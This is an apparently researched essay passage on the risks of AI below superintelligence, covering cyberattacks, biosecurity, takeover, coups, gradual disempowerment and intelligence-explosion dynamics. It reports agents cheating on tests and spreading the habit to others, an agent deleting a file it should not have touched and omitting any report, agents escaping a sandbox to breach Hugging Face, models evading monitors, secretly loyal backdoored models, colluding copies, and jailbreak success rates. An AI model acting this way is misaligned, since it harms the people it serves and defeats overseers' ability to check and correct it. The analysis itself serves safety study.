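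The FBI then warned on 5 December that campaigns using AI had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the agency calling these campaigns "SI-enabled". The FBI used the term to follow Trump's order on names and did not mean that anyone had attacked with superintelligence. Intruders had recently entered an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China, using an AI tool called Artex, though China denies this.

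Over the same period, the number of known software flaws has more than doubled, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with finding most of the new ones. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) and NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) give these figures:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded, by VulnCheck's count | under 50,000 | over 100,000 by mid-November |
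| Flaws that the US agency CISA confirmed attackers had used | 245 | 283 so far |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack | 120 days | 80 days in the first half |
| Microsoft flaws whose fix users must install | 1,209 | 4,265 so far |

VulnCheck also reports that attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has not changed. If the share stays constant while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number that attackers use doubles too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. CISA's figure rose by only 16%, perhaps because the agency lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which often surfaces months later. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026),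 a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

The shorter time to a first attack matters more for a managed world because institutions have only that long to respond. When VulnCheck published flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigeration, somebody tried to use one of them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the main US database. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets, and investigators found controllers of the same brand among the compromised equipment. AI lets more people attempt attacks like that, although they are possible without it.

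The NCSC has good reasons for thinking defenders can cope. It has seen no new kinds of weakness, and it says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The AI tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, at least until someone designs quieter ones. According to IT Pro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. But organisations have known about these weaknesses for decades and still haven't fixed them. Kara Sprague, who runs the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that AI had made flaws much cheaper to find but not to fix, and that technology in general was less secure than a year earlier.

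Staying below superintelligence would barely reduce the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, because attackers are succeeding with models well behind the frontier. It would prevent the worse danger of a system that could find a way into any network faster than anyone could close the gaps. So far, the harm has mostly come slowly enough for companies to survive it, and most of those that lost data and money have recovered.

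### Why biology may favour the attacker

Software companies can send a repair to a billion machines in a day, but nobody can protect human bodies that quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine designers had a candidate within days, but the first person outside a trial received a dose only in December. Although this was the fastest vaccine development in history, governments had recorded about 1.8 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year.

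Defenders also get less practice against disease than against computer attacks. A bank can hire hackers to attack its network and then fix whatever they find, but nobody can release a disease to see how a city copes. Most computer attacks need the attacker to keep working, while an epidemic spreads by itself and causes deaths that can't be undone by restoring a backup.

The main protection against biological attacks has been that the weapons are hard to make. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists but still failed to make one that worked. Such weapons can also infect the attacker's own side, so few groups want them. AI could make them easier to develop by answering questions that used to require an experienced colleague, although an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

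AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but the refusals are not reliable. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, single attempts to get round these safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them against Astra would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, companies can close suspicious accounts, and getting a forbidden answer is still a long way from having a weapon. Even so, refusal rates that would be excellent for most purposes are too low when one success could kill millions of people.

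A limit on superintelligence would reduce this danger somewhat, because it would rule out systems that could design diseases no human expert could. It would do little about systems that give many more people the help of a good expert. Air filters, screening of DNA orders and faster vaccines address that problem directly, and they would be needed with or without a limit.

### Many copies of an ordinary expert

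An AI system might escape human control without being smarter than people, just as an army can overthrow a government that is better educated than the army's generals. A million copies of an expert-level system would have advantages over a million human experts.

One danger is that copies of an AI model could keep a conspiracy secret more easily than people can. Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks. If each of 1,000 conspirators had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be about one in 23,000. Copies of one model run on the same weights, so if one copy would keep quiet, most of the others probably would too. A copy that gains control of a server can also start another one there. And a company may use the same model to write its software, review that software and watch for intruders, which leaves the copies checking each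 other.

Bad behaviour can spread between copies even if they don't begin with a shared plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six frontier models to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

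These agents were cheating on tests, which is far less serious than seizing power, and Vaid's instructions practically invited them to. But the result is evidence against using many copies to keep each other honest. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so limiting which agents can see each other's work should contain the problem.

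Cheating rates vary greatly between models. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 ordinary work scenarios and published the share of runs in which each cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without filing a report. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

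| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best cheating rate, 0.8%, is low for a single employee, but at that rate a company whose agents did 100,000 tasks a day would have 800 cases of cheating a day. The true rate in daily work is probably lower, since Gray Swan's researchers choose situations that tempt a model to cheat. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the firm's view that even cheating of little consequence is a warning about settings where more is at stake.

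The best-known incident of summer 2026 supports that view. In July, in the first widely reported escape of its kind, a group of OpenAI agents got out of the controlled environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The UK AI Security Institute told models to escape weak simulated environments and found that recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones when it could see only their actions.

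Users report many smaller failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 accounts of agents misbehaving. The most common complaint, in about 43% of accounts, is overeagerness, such as doing more than the user asked. The site's software rated 121 accounts severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the accounts, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

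Some security professionals think the fear is overdone, including Corey Thuen, founder of the security firm Gravwell, who told IT Brew that a lot of the talk about AI "going rogue" is marketing hype. AI companies do benefit when people think their products are frighteningly powerful, but Hugging Face is a separate company, and the break-in was real.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is much more worried. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Gray Swan's results are evidence of such gaming, at least for some models. They support the step from gaming a test to taking over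 much less, because a takeover would require systems to keep up a plan against active opposition for weeks or months.

### Why people might still stop them

The best reason to expect that people could catch systems no smarter than an expert is that such a plan would take many steps. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting somebody, a plan with 50 steps would go unnoticed only about 8% of the time. Expert-level systems make mistakes, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that even the best current systems make many in long, open-ended work. Once people notice, they can revoke passwords, cut off a data centre's network or switch off its power. A rogue population of AI systems would also need chips, which are expensive, easy to detect in large numbers and already used by people who would notice their loss.

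Defenders would have AI too, including models from competing companies that don't share the rogue system's weights. In real attacks, the NCSC finds AI attackers easy to detect, and TechCrunch described OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach as noisy, fast and "not unstoppable". METR's October review concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of their limited capabilities.

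These dangers could grow even if AI stays below the threshold of superintelligence. If better systems cut the chance of detection at each step from 5% to 1%, the same 50-step plan would succeed unnoticed about 60% of the time. Switching off a system also becomes harder once hospitals, banks and power companies run on it, because the people who would have to give the order know how much harm it would do. An expert-level system might stay in place without having to defeat anyone if removing it would do more damage than leaving it alone.

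Staying below superintelligence reduces the danger of losing control more than it reduces the other dangers in this section. People could win a contest for control with AI systems below that level, but they would still need monitors that don't depend on copies of the system being monitored, and a way to switch off important services without causing a disaster.

### Taking over a state with very few people

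Rogue AI systems could become able to defeat everyone else, but so could a small group of people whose AI systems do exactly what the group tells them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe this second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

According to one argument, states have usually been protected from coups because a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the Soviet leadership tried to take power, but commanders of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

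Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar then set out three ways in which a small group could come to control such systems:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces people in the army and the civil service with AI systems built to obey the leader personally, rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** A few people at an AI company train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everybody. Governments buy it, it passes their security tests, and it acts for its real masters later. If companies use such a model to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
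- **Exclusive access.** Company executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and break into networks.

A group with any of these advantages could attempt an ordinary military coup. An elected leader could instead remove courts and rivals step by step, and a company could build up its own force. They might not need to outgun the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when everyone else stayed out of the way.

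Capable AI could help an illegitimate government stay in power even while its army still consists mainly of people. Replacing infantry would probably take many years and be hard to hide, but software could do much of the work of reading messages, finding organisers and running ministries after the officials have resigned, without any robots. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 employees, and many more informants, to watch 16 million people. A government with capable AI might need a few hundred.

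As defences against a coup, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with one, have outsiders test them for hidden loyalties and share their best models with several independent parties. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. But a system that disobeys illegal orders has to judge for itself what is illegal, and a government might reasonably worry about weapons that can overrule their commanders. Making AI less obedient reduces the danger of a coup but makes losing control of the AI more likely. Clear laws about who may give which orders would help with both problems but would not remove this trade-off.

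A limit below superintelligence would mainly reduce the danger from exclusive access, because no group could get far enough ahead of its rivals to overwhelm them in every field at once. It would leave the other two dangers largely unchanged. Soldiers and officials are not superintelligent, so the systems a plotter replaces them with need only be competent and obedient. The limit could make things worse if governments exempted their own laboratories from it.

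### Losing influence as people stop being needed

People could lose power even if no one plans to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without people. Workers can strike or leave, citizens can vote or stop paying taxes, and audiences can ignore what they dislike. As AI takes over the work, these forms of influence weaken, even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

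Rich countries raise roughly half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from work. A government that depends on those taxes has a strong reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the money came from companies running AI instead. Some oil states already have less need to bargain with their citizens because they can fund themselves from oil.

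Changes in one area then worsen problems in the others. Companies that earn their money from AI can spend more on lobbying, and politicians pass laws that favour them. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, people may find it harder to notice what is happening or to agree on what to do about it. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that insisted on employing people would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that slowed down might fear falling behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans could lose their influence permanently.

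Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, objected that people with trustworthy AI systems could ask them what was going wrong and act on the advice, and that people would still own things and have votes. This is a strong reply if the problem is ignorance, but weaker if the problem is competition. An AI adviser can warn a business owner that replacing all the workers with AI will eventually hurt society, but an owner who is the only one to refuse will still go bankrupt.

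It is also unclear whether owning capital would protect people if AI systems made all the decisions about how to use it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a January 2025 essay that it would not do so for long. Europe's landed aristocrats are a partial precedent. They owned most of the wealth and ran most of the governments, but still lost much of their influence to people who understood industry better. However, this took several generations, and many aristocrats stayed rich.

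Retired people are a better case for the optimists. Few of them work, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Their influence might survive only because working people expect to grow old and care about their own parents, and AI systems and their owners might not have similar reasons to protect people who don't work. But the example shows that people can have power without being useful, and that laws and habits can protect those whose work nobody needs. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI's effects will spread slowly, societies will also have time to change their tax systems and laws before the old incentives disappear.

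How much a limit would help depends on where it is set. An AI that matches a competent worker at a tenth of the cost will replace that worker without exceeding human ability. A limit set at "greatly exceeds humans" would therefore allow most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whereas Aguirre's ban on AGI would slow it much more. Even a high limit would reduce and delay the danger, though not remove it, if it left people better than AI at some valuable work, because employers would still need them for that work.

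### Handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI decide for them. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

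There is a serious argument for letting AI make some decisions. If an AI system made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors at a certain task, a hospital that insisted on a doctor's judgement would be choosing to let some patients die. The argument against this is that people can't correct a decision-maker they no longer understand or can no longer remove, and that being right most of the time doesn't give anyone the authority to rule. The two arguments conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the first is about particular tasks and the second is about government.

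Amodei makes the same distinction, between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task such as driving a car. The distinction works well for cars, since the passenger picks the destination and can take a taxi home if the system fails. It works less well for decisions about who gets a loan, a visa or a prison sentence, because each is a task but together they are a large part of governing. An official who approves 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has just over a minute for each one, which leaves little practical control over decisions that are legally the official's.

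A limit that stopped AI short of superintelligence would weaken the case for handing government over to it, because nobody could claim that the systems were wiser than every human institution. It would make almost no difference to smaller decisions, which organisations give to AI when it is cheap and good enough, as many have already started to do. The danger there is that people lose the ability to check the work that matters, which can happen even if every system involved is well below expert level. To keep that ability, a court or ministry would have to pay for enough people with the time and skill to disagree with the AI, even after it had been right for years.

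## Whether AI development would stay below the threshold

A court that employs enough people to check its AI system can still lose control of it if a better system replaces the old one every few months. The case for a managed world therefore depends on AI development stopping at some level and staying there. This is harder to arrange for AI than for most technologies because very capable AI can do AI research, so the systems that a limit permits could also be used to exceed it.

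### The feedback argument

A machine that can improve machines is not enough to cause Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose each new machine is 10% better at research than the last, but the next improvement is always twice as hard to find. Each step then takes about 1.8 times as long as the one before, so no explosion happens. Bostrom's 2014 book expressed the growth rate of intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the resistance to improvement, but he had no measurements of either.

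Forethought's paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) tries to estimate the ratio. It considers what would happen once AI systems could do all of a company's AI research. The simplest version of the paper's model assumes that the company gets no new chips, so only its software improves. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, and they improve the software further.

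The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 41% more efficient if r is 0.5.

The time between doublings follows in four steps:

1. Efficiency grows as total effort to the power r, so it doubles when total effort has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r).
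2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers are twice as productive, so they supply effort twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but the researchers supply it twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long and progress speeds up. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

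| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | under 8 months |

The table covers the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, with 1.2 as their central value. They conclude that the loop would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, with about a 20% chance of more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The loop also can't run forever, because software must have some maximum efficiency, and r would fall as developers approached it.

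Researchers estimate r by comparing past effort with past results. If total effort in a field grew fourfold (two doublings) while the computation needed for a given result fell to a sixth (about 2.6 doublings of efficiency), r is about 1.3. Epoch AI's researchers got roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition, on either side of 1. AI companies added researchers and chips during the same years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of the two produced the gains.

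### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Most objections to the model start from the fact that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the labour while the chips stay fixed then makes research only about 1.46 times as fast. Putting this into the derivation above, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 the factor is 1.22, so progress that would have sped up slows down instead. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded about 1.8.

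Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. If experiments became more efficient exactly as fast as software improved, the factor would return to 0.89. The truth probably lies between these cases. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but they can't be sure that an idea works at the largest scale without a large run. And a company that learns to train today's model in a tenth of the time may prefer to train a bigger model that takes as long as before.

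In practice, the supply of chips is not fixed either. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which under the same formula would speed up research by about 1.6 times a year even if AI contributed no labour. So the objection gives little reason to expect development to stop by itself. But it does offer some hope to people who want a limit, because if progress depends heavily on chips, governments could slow it by restricting them.

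### What METR found at Anthropic

No company has automated all of its AI research, but outsiders can measure how much AI speeds up research that people still direct. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

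METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

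The result also depends on which models METR includes. With models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The data also included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists by codename. Their scores, by contrast, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Most, but not all, of the METR team settled on a doubling.

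METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that share would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

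Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was close to METR's, but its public statement was more reassuring. Brinsa reports that in August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

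### Why other measurements give larger numbers

Some figures from inside Anthropic are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight, and one of its earlier experiments is a good reason to doubt them. Software developers in that experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

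Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as they did before AI wrote most of it. The company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. To estimate the real gain, Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. In a standard economic model, research output then grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He lowers this to about 2.5, partly because AI helps most with the code that matters least. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.8 implied by METR's assessment.

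| Measure at Anthropic, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity | 12 times |
| Code produced per engineer | 8 times |
| Kwa's estimate of a researcher's total output | about 2.5 times |
| Pace of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.9 times |

The productivity increase gets smaller as the measure gets closer to progress in AI itself. This would be expected if coding was only part of the work and experiments still had to wait for chips. A company could therefore report very large productivity gains long before the feedback loop became strong.

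Nobody knows how soon that might happen. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. A simpler model that Kwa published in February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation in about 2032. A treaty that took three years to negotiate could be ready before the last of these dates but not the others.

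### Pressures that don't depend on AI researchers

Even if AI contributed nothing to research, people would keep getting more out of the chips they already have. This weakens caps on training compute and increases what existing data centres can do. If the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability fell by a factor of three each year, a data centre that can run 10,000 agents on that model today could run 270,000 in three years without any new chips. A pause that left chip factories working would make this worse, because the first developer to break the pause would have much more hardware than anyone had when it began.

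Governments also can't recall a model once its developer has published the weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a model to follow instructions, a few weeks after Meta had released it to researchers. Extra training can also make models harder to supervise. METR reported in April 2026 that a small amount of training made four models better at controlling what they wrote in their visible reasoning, raising their average success rate from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike the ones used in training. Such training usually adds much less capability than a new generation of models does, so a model released well below a threshold may stay below it, but one released just under it probably won't.

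Competition also makes even a small lead valuable. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Companies spend much of that money on chips, so a company that sells the best model can more easily afford to build the next one. AI research would add to the advantage. If one company improved its models at 1.8 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4 times, the leader's advantage over the rival would grow each year by nearly five months of progress at the old pace.

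A statement backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reprinted it in a newsletter. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*.

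Developers would still compete under an effective limit, because the best permitted model would win the most customers. Fishing boats gather along the edges of marine reserves because the best legal catch is there. Developers would likewise have a motive to build models just below the threshold, where a small measurement error could put them over it.

### What might slow development anyway

Sceptics argue that AI research has too many slow parts for runaway progress. Some work still needs human judgement, some experiments take months, and developers may run out of good training data for skills that software can't score. METR found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

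One slow part can hold back the whole process. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Kwa's calculation gives some evidence of how strict such limits are. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of human thought, and thinking took half of a researcher's time, the amount of code could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. So either the limit is looser than that or much of the new code is barely useful, and Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. His colleagues at METR now use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks.

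The recent acceleration might also come from causes that won't repeat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of capability had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, a new method that developers can introduce only once. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump in capability may have come from a larger training run. It estimated a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where the analyst placed the change in trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

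METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. The evidence that Anthropic removed also included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Slow adoption, the main brake that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, matters less here because an AI laboratory can use its own models immediately. Even if the sceptics are right about everything else, they have shown only that development would be slower. Before any speed-up, the length of task that AI could complete was already doubling several times in two years. A world that relied on bottlenecks alone would still reach the threshold, but at a later date.

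### Which evidence would decide

Better historical data probably won't settle the value of r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. One design would give several teams the same research problem and vary their labour and chips separately. If doubling the labour with fixed chips made progress about 46% faster, that would match Greenblatt's formula. If it made almost no difference, chips would be the limit, and AI researchers could not speed up progress much by themselves. A commenter on the post would rather study the real tasks that AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing so, such as poor generalisation or an inability to learn on the job. The experiments would show what happens after automation, while studying the tasks would show how close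 automation is.

The pace over the next year will also help show what caused the acceleration. If AI is driving it, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. If hiring or a new training method caused most of it, the pace should level off near twice the old rate or fall back. METR would need a more precise measurement to tell these apart, because its current range of 1.3 to 3 times is compatible with both. Anthropic could help by publishing more of the evidence. In November its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), promised that the company would provide its own analysis of its speed.

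If chips are the main constraint on AI progress, a cap on computing power would keep AI capabilities fairly steady, and inspectors could enforce it mostly by counting hardware. If not, governments would also have to control the research that AI systems do on permitted chips. That is much harder to police because, from outside a data centre, agents testing new training methods look much like agents repairing a website.

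## What happened with nuclear weapon yields

People who believe governments could keep AI below a chosen level of capability sometimes cite nuclear weapons, whose yields grew more than 3,000-fold in 16 years and then stopped growing. A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton is a million tons.

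| Year | Weapon | Yield | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Hiroshima bomb | 15 kilotons | Used in war |
| 1952 | First US hydrogen device | 10 megatons | Tested |
| 1954 | Castle Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Tested |
| 1954 | Sundial (US) | 10,000 megatons | Proposed, never built |
| 1961 | Tsar Bomba (Soviet Union) | 100 megatons by design | Tested at 50 megatons |
| 1960s | Mark 41 (US) | about 25 megatons | Largest bomb the US ever deployed |
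| 2021 | B83 (US) | 1.2 megatons | Largest in the US arsenal that year |

Nobody has tested a nuclear weapon larger than the Soviet bomb of 1961, but it is less clear whether anybody decided that yields should stop there. Drawing on declassified American files and Russian memoirs, the historian Alex Wellerstein found in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) that American officials who publicly called the Soviet bomb pointless were privately studying bombs as large or larger.

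### A bomb with no upper limit

The Hiroshima bomb got its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Designers can't increase a fission bomb's yield very far, because they must keep its fuel from starting a chain reaction too early, and this gets harder as they add fuel. The largest pure fission bomb ever tested, in 1952, yielded about 500 kilotons.

A hydrogen bomb avoids the problem. In the design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel, which can set off a larger one. Fusion fuel doesn't start reacting by itself, however much there is, so designers can keep adding more. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had foreseen this in 1949, when they opposed building the weapon because its destructive power would have "no inherent limit". *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012)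 quotes their warning that it might become a weapon of genocide.

The United States exploded Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands in 1954. Its designers had expected a yield of about 6 megatons (8 according to Burr and Montford (2003), *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), but it reached 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the more common kind, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and made extra fusion fuel. The explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew.

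Four months later Teller went to the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons. He proposed a 1,000-megaton bomb called Gnomon, which would set off a 10,000-megaton bomb called Sundial. Sundial would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to a 1963 study that Wellerstein cites, a weapon of that size exploding 28 miles up could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, roughly the size of France.

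One committee member was "shocked" and thought Sundial would contaminate the Earth. Rabi called it an advertising stunt. But Teller's laboratory at Livermore had written at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place, and outsiders can't tell why because censors have blacked out nearly every word of the reports.

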